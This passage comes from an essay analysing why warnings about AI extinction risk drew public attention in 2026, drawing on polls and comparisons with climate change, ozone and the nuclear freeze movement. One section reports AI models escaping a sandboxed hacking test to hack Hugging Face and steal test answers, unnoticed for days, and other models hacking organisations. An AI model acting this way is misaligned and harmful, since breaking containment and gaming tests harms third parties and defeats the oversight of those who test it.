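Quitting makes a warning more believable, because someone who only wanted to promote the company would have stayed. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). But he said this the day after the post, when it had already spread widely, so the lost shares can't explain why it first spread. He also still owned shares in OpenAI.

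Hubinger's number was easy to understand. Axios observes that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crashing. But Hinton had given a similar number years earlier, and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. The near date wasn't new either. *AI 2027* had already described human extinction within a few years, and dates had made little difference in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

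Open support from people still working at Anthropic was more unusual. It is harder for a company to dismiss a departing researcher as disgruntled when the head of a safety team agrees. Hubinger also spoke weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, when a warning that its product might kill everyone could have cost the company money. Many people still saw the statement as deliberate fear marketing or a blunder.

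Commentators disagree about whether insiders deserve this trust. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who see AI models before the public does. Interconnects, a newsletter by an AI researcher who considers total extinction too unlikely to discuss, calls Coxon sincere but argues that life inside these companies distorts people's judgement of technical progress. In a poll for Politico, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26% called the warnings marketing. The question was about AI leaders in general, so the poll may understate trust in someone who had resigned.

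Preparation also helped. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, and Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview the same day with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns of catastrophe. Interconnects calls this opportunistic media coordination but doubts that anyone involved expected such a response.

Luck may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and it can turn small differences at the start into enormous ones.

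Suppose 1,000 people share a post at first, and each person who shares it leads an average of r others to share it. If r is below 1, the total number of people who share it is 1,000 / (1 − r). That is 10,000 people if r is 0.9 and a million if r is 0.999, so an 11% increase in r makes the post spread a hundred times as far. Coxon's post had about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's, but this doesn't mean it was a hundred times as convincing.

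All these explanations also came after the post had spread. If one of five warnings spreads widely, anyone can find a way it differed from the other four.

### What had already changed

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the public agenda. Two disclosures in July 2026 seemed likely to become focusing events for AI. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible.

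The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with their usual safeguards removed, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Instead of solving one of the tests, the models broke out and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI didn't notice for several days. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, beginning as early as April.

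The incidents seem to have done limited damage, but they weakened two common reasons for doubt: that AI does only what someone programs it to do, and that it is not yet a threat. But most people in Engagious' test audiences that summer had not heard of the OpenAI incident.

The technology had also become more impressive. Interconnects compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which it says had since been dried out by the attack on Hugging Face and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By 1 September, AI was helping attackers target critical infrastructure, according to a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

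Americans had been turning against AI for months. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March and found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive one. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

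Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March, just as Sharma resigned. On 18 July, the campaign group Humans First coordinated 142 protests against data centres in 42 states. Lichtenberg thinks this anger prepared people for Coxon's warning. More plausibly, it made them more willing to believe that AI companies were behaving recklessly, but not that AI could cause extinction, since a high electricity bill is no evidence of that.

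### What the polls show

The best test of whether the warnings changed opinion would be the same poll question asked shortly before and after 8 September. Most of the available polls come from different firms and use different questions.

For the months before the resignation, Android Central gives further results from the YouGov poll of October 2025, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey by The Argument. For the weeks after it, the sources include the Politico poll, an AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), and a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by the Taiwanese site yam News in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

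| Date | People asked | View | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | US adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |
| October 2025 | US adults | AI is likely to become too advanced for humans to control | 63% | Android Central |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% | Jain |
| Published June 2026 | Americans | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | Center for AI Safety |
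| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| 30 September–5 October 2026 | Registered voters | Worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future | 62% | yam News |
| Published 8 October 2026 | Americans | AI is developing too fast | 64% | Bull |

The 53% of October 2025 and the 63% of September 2026 are weak evidence that fear of extinction rose by ten points, because it is easier to agree that there is a moderate risk of something than that it is likely. The comparison looks even weaker beside The Argument's 27%, from between those two polls. Taken at face value, the three figures would mean that fear of extinction had halved in about seven months and then more than doubled in three and a half.

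The two questions about the speed of AI development are the most closely matched, and their results differ by one point. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, sampling error could hide a rise of about five points, but is unlikely to hide a much larger one. Quinnipiac likewise found that views of AI in daily life barely changed between March and September.

Still, some kinds of concern probably grew. YouGov described concerns about AI as rising quickly in its American poll of 18–21 September, in which 45% of independents called the risks very serious. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing development to reduce the risks and 31% favoured continuing.

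More voters still worried about jobs than about extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters considered AI a threat to American workers, and 62% worried about losing control of it. Yet the public wanted the government to do more. In the same poll, 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress.

YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. Older YouGov surveys had instead asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that only 5% of Britons picked robots or AI in 2016, but the share rose by ten points in 2023. That rise was ambiguous in the same way as the alarm of 2026, because it followed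 both the spread of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement.

### Whether the attention lasted

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades. At first, experts are alarmed but the public takes little notice. A dramatic event causes general alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem. People then learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. Interest usually settles at a higher level than before the alarm, and any agencies or programmes that governments created tend to remain.

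Downs expected this pattern when a problem does not hurt most people directly, when a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and when it is not exciting enough to hold attention. AI existential risk fits the first two conditions well, since the catastrophe has not happened and rich companies benefit from building AI. It may not fit the third, because AI systems keep doing newsworthy things.

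By early October, people were already learning how hard a solution would be. Ramkumar had said on 9 September that politicians agreed on the need for rules but not on what the rules should be. President Trump then announced that several leading AI developers had accepted safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements were voluntary and specified no consequences for breaking them.

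Other problems still ranked above AI. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026), based on a poll of 2–5 October, found that inflation mattered more to Americans than at any other time in the four years it had topped the list. Few people still named AI in answer to Gallup's open-ended question. In late October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that Britons worried mainly about privacy and trust, and that half of them used AI every week.

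AI stayed in the news for other reasons. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter headlines moved from the resignation to talks between the United States and China in late September, cyberattacks in late October and the midterm elections in November. But a specialist newsletter covers AI whether or not the wider public is interested.

In November, the center led a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking that gained more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. *AISN #86* reports that Anthropic went public the next day and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors could have believed the warning and still bought shares, because one person's refusal would not have stopped the company.

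None of this proves that the alarm is over. Downs set no timetable for the cycle, so almost any three months of polls would fit it, and another incident could start it again.

### Messenger, events and the two explanations

The two warnings most like Coxon's suggest different reasons why Coxon's drew a stronger response. Sharma had resigned from the same company seven months earlier and received much less attention, which suggests that the events in between explain the difference. The letter from AI company staff came after the July incidents, and its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. It still drew a weaker political response, which suggests that who spoke and how they did so mattered. The signatories asked for tools to pace AI development, and signing did not mean resigning.

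Neither comparison isolates one cause. Compared with Sharma, Coxon named a nearer and more definite danger and had colleagues who backed him publicly. The September warnings also came several weeks after the letter, so people had had more time to hear about the break-outs.

The messenger and the events may also have worked only in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider's warning alone would have caught the attention of 2% of adults, the hacking incidents alone another 2%, and both together 20%. At least 16 of those 20 points would then require both causes, and no calculation could fairly divide the credit for those 16 between them.

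The speed of the response counts against the strongest form of the Human-limits explanation. If people were permanently unable to take an interest in extinction, it would not have become a major public topic within two days. A weaker form could still be true, because people can pay attention to a risk without being concerned about it. The break-outs had also just given people the easily remembered examples that Yudkowsky thought extinction lacked.

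The weaker form also fits AI's continuing low rank. In The Argument's poll, conducted before the alarm, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 25% thought so but didn't name AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters, then, both expected extinction and named AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 6% of all voters who named AI. People who expected extinction were hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority, so a warning that convinced many more people might still leave its rank almost unchanged.

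The episode supports the Communication explanation's claims about messengers and reach, but it counts against the idea that better wording would have been enough. The 2023 extinction statement was already short and clear, and Hinton had already given the public a numerical estimate of the risk, yet neither had the same effect as Coxon's warning. That warning came with a resignation and a summer of hacking incidents, which better wording could not have supplied.

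Campaigners can help the next insider who wants to speak, for example by finding a reporter in advance and asking colleagues to confirm the account, but they can't control when an AI system will next break out of a test.

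## Climate change as the closest comparison

Campaigners have been warning the public about AI existential risk for only about three years. Others have been warning about climate change for much longer, and Gallup has tracked Americans' worry about it since 1989. If AI ranks low mainly because its campaigners are few and started late, climate change should rank much higher by now.

*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found that 66% of 1,068 American adults were at least somewhat worried about global warming in April. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026) also found that 66% worried a great deal or a fair amount. But Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that only 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change as the country's main problem in September 2026, the same share that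 named computers and technology.

| Measure | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried | 66% | 73% |
| Very worried | 29% | 38% |
| Important to their vote | 35% | 35% |
| Country's most important problem | 1% | 1% |

The AI figures in the first three rows come from the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls of autumn 2026. Their questions were worded differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. The climate figure in the third row comes from the fall 2025 edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind*, which also shows the drop within a single survey. In it, 35% of registered voters said global warming would be very important to their vote, but only 1% chose it as their most important voting issue, ranking it 17th of 25.

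Decades of warnings have therefore not given climate change a high rank. But concrete problems such as health care and crime can rank almost as low. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports that 73% of adults called the affordability of health care a very big problem in April, while 39% said this of climate change. In Gallup's poll that month, however, 3% named health care as the most important problem and 1% named the environment or climate.

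Climate change is also a test of a popular proposal for raising a danger's rank among public concerns, which is to connect it to something people already care about. In the Yale and George Mason report on voters, 64% said global warming was affecting their own cost of living, yet climate change still ranks far below prices. Someone who blames the climate for a grocery bill may tell a pollster that the problem is inflation. Warnings that tie AI to jobs could likewise make people rank unemployment higher without changing where they rank AI.

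Few people act on climate change either. In the same report, 49% of voters wanted the president and Congress to make it a high priority, but only 10% had contacted an official about it in the past year and 2% were taking part in a campaign. Another 29% said they would definitely or probably join one. If they followed through at the rate Battiston and colleagues found for petitions, about one in fourteen, the share of voters in campaigns would roughly double, to only about 4%.

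### What scientific knowledge does to concern

The simplest version of the Communication explanation is the information deficit model, the assumption that people fail to act on a risk because they lack facts about it. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this model on 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 mathematical word problems.

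People who scored higher on scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were slightly less worried about climate change. The correlations with concern were −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for skill with numbers. If ignorance kept concern low, people with higher scores should have been more worried.

The second result also fits poorly with the Human-limits explanation. Some psychologists argue that people underestimate climate change because they rely on gut reactions, which are weak for remote and abstract dangers. People who are good with numbers rely less on gut reactions, so on this account they should have been more worried than everyone else.

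Worldview mattered far more. The researchers compared people they call hierarchical individualists, who favour clear social ranks and dislike interference with business, with egalitarian communitarians, who favour equality and collective responsibility. The first group rated the risk at 3.15 on average and the second at 7.4. Among egalitarian communitarians, concern rose slightly with scientific knowledge and skill with numbers (a correlation of 0.08), but among hierarchical individualists it fell (−0.12). The two groups therefore disagreed most among members with the most knowledge and skill. Their views of nuclear power showed the same pattern.

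Kahan and colleagues explain this by the social consequences of holding an opinion. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends at work, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls the science a hoax. Neither person's opinion noticeably affects the climate, so each does best by agreeing with the people around them, and someone who knows more science is better at finding reasons to do so. Like the citizen who gains one cent from campaigning for an AI safety law, they can each act sensibly and still leave everyone worse off.

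The study is weaker evidence against giving people facts than its fame suggests. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern. The researchers also compared people who already knew different amounts of physics and biology, rather than giving anyone new information. Someone can know that electrons are smaller than atoms without knowing what climate scientists think.

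Many people do lack that second kind of knowledge. Among climate scientists, 97% agree that humans are changing the climate, but *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that 72% of its 10,527 participants underestimated that share. Earlier experiments reviewed in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) found that telling people about this consensus can strengthen their belief in climate change and their worry about it. So one well-chosen fact may help even if general education does not. Campaigners on AI have no equivalent fact, because experts disagree widely about the odds of catastrophe.

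The group-identity explanation is also open to question, because people who trust different sources could disagree more as they learn more, even if none of them cared what their friends thought. Kahan and colleagues call their account provisional and say it needs experimental testing.

The partisan division, whatever its cause, can't explain why climate change ranks so low. About half of American adults are Democrats or lean that way. Even if everyone who named the environment or climate in Gallup's September poll was in that half, only about 2% of Democrats would have named it. Yet 63% of Democrats told Pew that climate change was a very big problem. Politics strongly affects who worries about the climate, but hardly anyone on either side puts it first.

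### Eleven messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of climate messages. Between July 2022 and July 2023, researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Behavioural science experts had proposed the exercises, and earlier research supported them.

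The study measured four outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. The fourth outcome was how many pages they completed, up to eight, of a dull task that involved picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

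| Outcome | Exercise that did best | Change compared with control | What the same exercise did to tree planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points | Reduced it |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | +2.6 points | Reduced it |
| Willingness to share | Reading bleak messages that caused negative emotions | +12.1 percentage points | Reduced it |
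| Tree planting | None | No improvement | |

A different exercise worked best for each of the first three outcomes, and all three of those exercises reduced the only outcome that required real effort. The bleak messages made people much more willing to share information, but they lowered support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change. A campaigner who counted only shares would have missed that loss of support and kept using the messages.

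The fall in tree planting may not mean that the messages discouraged people. The exercises that reduced it also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for the time taken, five other exercises increased tree planting, including one about the scientific consensus. But the analysis was exploratory, and none of the five ranked first on any other outcome.

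The effects on belief and policy support may have been small partly because both were already high. Average belief was 85.7 out of 100 and average policy support was 72.2, which left little room for improvement. Several exercises changed belief most among people who were unsure. But most did little to raise policy support among people who firmly doubted climate change, even though their scores had the most room to rise.

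These results weaken the case for judging messages about AI by a single measure. Extinction might not have come last in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues if they had counted what people shared instead of asking what would make them act. Expert predictions are no substitute for measurement either. Academics who tried to predict how the climate exercises would affect American participants' tree planting did no better than a simple rule such as assuming no effect.

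Popularity with campaigners is an equally poor guide to what works. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of exercises, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change what they did. Yet the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund promote carbon footprint calculators, which the oil company BP helped to popularise. The study found that other approaches worked better, so its results don't imply that communication is useless.

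### Whether climate change feels far away

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), a review, found little evidence that people neglect climate change because it seems to threaten only distant places in the far future, as many campaigners assume. According to *Most people feel 'psychologically close' to climate change, find researchers* (2023), a summary of the review, polls covering as many as 121 countries showed that more than half of people thought climate change was happening now or would happen soon, and that it would affect their own area.

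Only 9 of 26 studies found the expected link between seeing climate change as close and acting on it. In some of them, people who saw it as affecting distant places wanted to do more. Researchers tried to make climate change feel closer in 30 experiments, and 25 of these failed to show that doing so increased action. These counts can mislead because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. But the large 63-country experiment had a similar result: the exercise that made climate change feel closer strengthened belief without increasing effort.

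Climate change still feels somewhat distant to many Americans. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 68% of Americans expected global warming to cause at least moderate harm to future generations, but only 45% expected it to harm them personally. Even so, YouGov (2026) found in February that nearly half of Americans expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes.

More Americans also now see the danger as personal. Gallup found that the share who expected global warming to threaten them or their way of life within their lifetime rose from 25% in 1997 to 45% in 2026. If distance were the main reason for climate change's low rank, that rise should have lifted it well above 1%.

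This evidence agrees with the failed replications of construal level theory and with Menon and Zhang's experiment on dates for AI's arrival.

### Misjudging what other people will do

People may do nothing about a shared danger because they underestimate how many others care. IZA's *Broad majority of global population supports climate action* describes a 2024 study by Peter Andre and colleagues, who surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and 89% wanted more political action. On average, people guessed that 43% of their compatriots would give the money. Our World in Data reports that people guessed too low in every country.

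Americans also underestimate how many others worry about climate change. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that people estimated, on average, that 43% of Americans worried about it, when 66% did. They have little chance to find this out in everyday life. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 69% rarely or never discussed global warming with family and friends, and only 17% heard people they knew mention it at least once a month.

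Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it resembles the smoke experiment, in which people stayed put because those around them looked calm. It doesn't fit neatly under either poor communication or human psychology, because people naturally look to others for guidance, but campaigners can correct wrong estimates of what others think.

Correcting people's underestimates of how many others believe in human-caused climate change seems to do very little. Geiger and colleagues surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries and found that they underestimated the share of believers in their country by between 7.5 percentage points (Indonesia) and 20.8 (Brazil). The researchers told some participants the true figure for their country. This made believers at most slightly more willing to voice their opinion, by 0.05 standard deviations, and was otherwise largely ineffective. A similar exercise in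 the 63-country experiment had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing.

The guesses may also be more reasonable than they look. People tend to underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones, whatever the subject. Respondents can also tell a pollster that they would give up 1% of their income without having to do it. Someone who guessed 43% may have been thinking of how many people would really pay, and that share could be even lower.

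Americans could also be underestimating how many others worry about AI, since most people who worry about it don't march or campaign publicly. A pollster could find out by asking people to guess how many others are concerned. The climate results suggest that publishing the true share would not do much by itself. Visible action, such as a crowded public meeting, might be more convincing than a percentage, but neither climate experiment tested that.

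### How far the comparison holds

Scientists have measured rising temperatures and the damage they cause, and 46% of Americans told Yale and George Mason that they had personally experienced the effects of global warming, but nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. If the Human-limits explanation is right, AI should therefore rank below climate change, yet Gallup records 1% for each. The comparison is rough because Gallup rounds its figures, and some people who name technology are probably thinking of jobs or social media.

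The remedies also differ. To stop burning fossil fuels, billions of people would have to change how they heat their homes and travel, and oil and coal producers have fought this for decades. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a government could regulate them without asking much of most voters. An AI law may therefore need less public enthusiasm than a carbon tax. But those companies are rich and have already begun to spend heavily on elections.

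The most worrying difference is time. The share of Americans who expect global warming to threaten their way of life rose by 20 points in 29 years, or about seven points a decade. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of this decade, in which case persuasion at that pace would be far too slow. Opinion about AI has moved faster among liberals since 2023, but it has not moved in the rest of the population.

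The climate lesson that best applies to AI despite these differences is that people will support a policy without giving the problem much priority. In the Yale and George Mason report on voters, only 11% of conservative Republicans wanted global warming to be a high priority for the government, but 56% supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. AI campaigners may therefore be able to win safety rules before the public considers AI a high priority, as polls about those rules already suggest.

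Keeping the rules in place is harder. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that during Donald Trump's second term, the government quickly reversed climate policies from the Biden years and earlier. It also says that Democrats and Republicans have differed by at least 51 percentage points throughout the past decade on whether the government should do more about global warming. In 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted it to do more.

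That division was much smaller in 2001, when Gallup found that 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed global warming on human pollution. The figures are now 90% and 28%, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 62. It grew because accepting the problem came to mean accepting the other party's solutions, not because Republicans became worse at science. Kahan and colleagues would expect roughly this reaction from people who value business and dislike restrictions on it.

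On AI, only liberals have followed this pattern so far. They have become more worried, as Democrats did about the climate, while conservatives' concern has stayed level. By contrast, the share of Republicans who worry a great deal about global warming has fallen to a record low of 6%. The parties' positions on AI are also less settled, and Pew Research Center found that half of adults agreed with neither party. But the remedy for AI risk, as for climate change, is to restrict an industry, so conservatives could come to see the warnings as an excuse for regulation.

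An early sign would be well-informed conservatives becoming less worried about AI than other conservatives, while well-informed liberals became more worried than other liberals. Kahan and colleagues found this pattern for climate change in 2012. In YouGov's surveys, people who used AI or knew more about it were more worried overall.

They advise using messengers from different communities and offering policies that people with different values can accept. This is probably easier before an issue becomes associated with one party, and the AI safety community still has some conservative allies, such as Steve Bannon. Waiting is also riskier for the AI safety community than for climate campaigners. A climate law repealed under one president can be restored under the next, though only after several years of added emissions. If dangerous AI systems arrive within a single presidential term, campaigners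 whose only allies are out of office may not get another chance.

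## Ozone, nuclear weapons, asteroids and pandemics

Governments have acted much faster on some dangers than on climate change, even though those dangers were just as hard to see. In 1987, thirteen years after scientists first suspected that common industrial gases were damaging the ozone layer, governments agreed to halve production of those gases. NASA has practised deflecting an asteroid, although astronomers know of none that is likely to hit Earth soon. Huge crowds protested against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, but the issue then dropped out of public debate. Preparations for pandemics have stayed poor even after COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. The four cases also differ in how much the public had to care before anyone acted.

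### Ozone

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. Because chlorine is a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. According to Masters's *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, they calculated that the world would lose 5% to 7% of its ozone by 1995 and 30% to 50% by 2050 if CFC production grew by 10% a year until 1990 and then levelled off. Nobody had yet observed the damage, so the warning rested on theory, as warnings about AI existential risk largely do.

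Many Americans believed it anyway. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that they soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Sunstein says they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans was no hardship. In 1971, researchers had estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year. By that estimate, the ozone loss forecast for 1995 would cause 35,000 to 49,000 extra cases a year.

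The chemical industry fought back. A senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that a DuPont spokesman said the industries connected with CFCs accounted for $8 billion a year and 200,000 American jobs. But in 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other large companies followed. This put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols.

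Then progress stopped for several years. The European public was fairly indifferent, and European governments refused to copy the American ban. In 1982 and 1983, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Americans lost interest too. Kasperson notes in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness* that ozone was missing from the environmental worries people volunteered to pollsters from 1983 to 1985.

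In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss. Scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs were to blame, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the frightening image of a "hole" drew attention that a declining trend never could have. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek strong international controls, and in September governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000.

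Even then, ozone was not a high priority for the public. In a poll taken a few months after the agreement, 47% of Americans called the destruction of the ozone layer very serious. Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that it ranked only 14th among 28 environmental problems, behind contaminated tap water. Governments acted on ozone despite the same gap between concern and salience that AI has now.

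The main reasons were economic. By the mid-1980s, DuPont made little money from CFCs. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. Refrigerator makers could absorb the higher price because the gas was a small part of their product's cost. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. Inside the Reagan administration, sceptical budget officials lost the argument after the president's economists concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. The economists and the EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million such deaths by 2165.

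The United States used almost half the world's CFCs in the 1970s, and Sunstein argues that it would have gained by making the cuts even if no other country had joined in. So the United States, at least, did not face the collective-action problem that discourages a citizen from campaigning for an AI safety law.

Pielke concludes that an issue need not be a top public priority for governments to act. This is convincing for 1987 but less so for the 1970s. The fall in aerosol sales left American factories with too much capacity and kept the real price of CFCs flat for more than a decade, which is partly why DuPont was willing to give them up. Shoppers who switched deodorants in 1975 helped change what the industry wanted in 1986, even though many of them had probably forgotten the issue by then.

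The agreement has worked. Sunstein reported that 183 countries had ratified it and that emissions had fallen by more than 95%. WMO, the United Nations weather agency, expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) describes further progress.

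For AI, the nearest equivalent to DuPont's change of mind would be a leading company that expected to earn more under strict safety rules than without them. DuPont could sell a safer product instead, but an AI company that stopped building more powerful systems might have only its existing ones to sell while its competitors kept improving theirs.

### Nuclear weapons

Americans in the early 1980s already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most people expected almost total destruction. About 70% rated their own chances of survival as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. In a Pittsburgh survey, respondents on average put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three.

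Yet people seldom worried about nuclear war. When they described one, they used about twice as many abstract images as concrete ones, and they spoke more of ruined buildings than of injured people. Fiske compares the average American to a friend with cancer who has a one-third chance of dying and goes on with life as normal. Fiske sums up what people did about the threat as "Most people do nothing". This is some of the best evidence for the Human-limits explanation, because the public had believed the warning for decades. But Fiske also notes that most people do little about any political issue, and that there was no evidence they expected their actions to have any effect.

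The minority who acted thought about nuclear war more often than everyone else, pictured it in more detail and believed that citizens could help prevent it, though they were not much more opposed to nuclear weapons. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought war was likely, but they believed people could survive it rather than prevent it. People with similar expectations of war acted differently depending on what they thought would work.

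#### The freeze campaign

In 1979, peace groups were already calling for the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, suggested that they demand the same of the Soviet Union, and told them that most Americans would then agree, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The resulting "freeze" proposal called for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

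The campaign grew quickly. In November 1980 it won votes in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts. In June 1982 nearly a million people joined a rally in New York, by Wittner's count, and that autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. The votes that year covered about a third of the American electorate. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72%. But a million marchers were only about 0.4% of the population, so a movement can be very large while most people do nothing.

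Forsberg's change is good evidence for the Communication explanation, because Fiske found that people strongly supported a mutual freeze but not a one-sided one. However, world events changed as well as the message. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Reagan administration then began a large arms build-up while some officials spoke of surviving a nuclear war. One said that everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a late-1981 poll in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years.

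The freeze never became law. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in 1983, after Reagan's supporters had amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed. The Senate defeated a similar resolution. Reagan easily won re-election in 1984, news coverage declined, and by the late 1980s the movement had disappeared from public view.

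Historians disagree about whether antinuclear campaigning changed policy, but Wittner thinks it did. In April 1982, shortly after members of Congress introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later met Western campaigners and credited antiwar organisations with influencing his thinking. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had cut their arsenals.

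Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, uses White House memos to show how seriously officials took the campaign. One adviser recommended borrowing the word "freeze" to win over some of its supporters. Maar argues that the administration took away the movement's momentum in 1983 by proposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system for shooting down missiles. Other historians credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. The memos prove that the White House feared the movement, but not that the movement caused the later treaties. The treaties came only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when the campaign was already fading.

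#### *The Day After*

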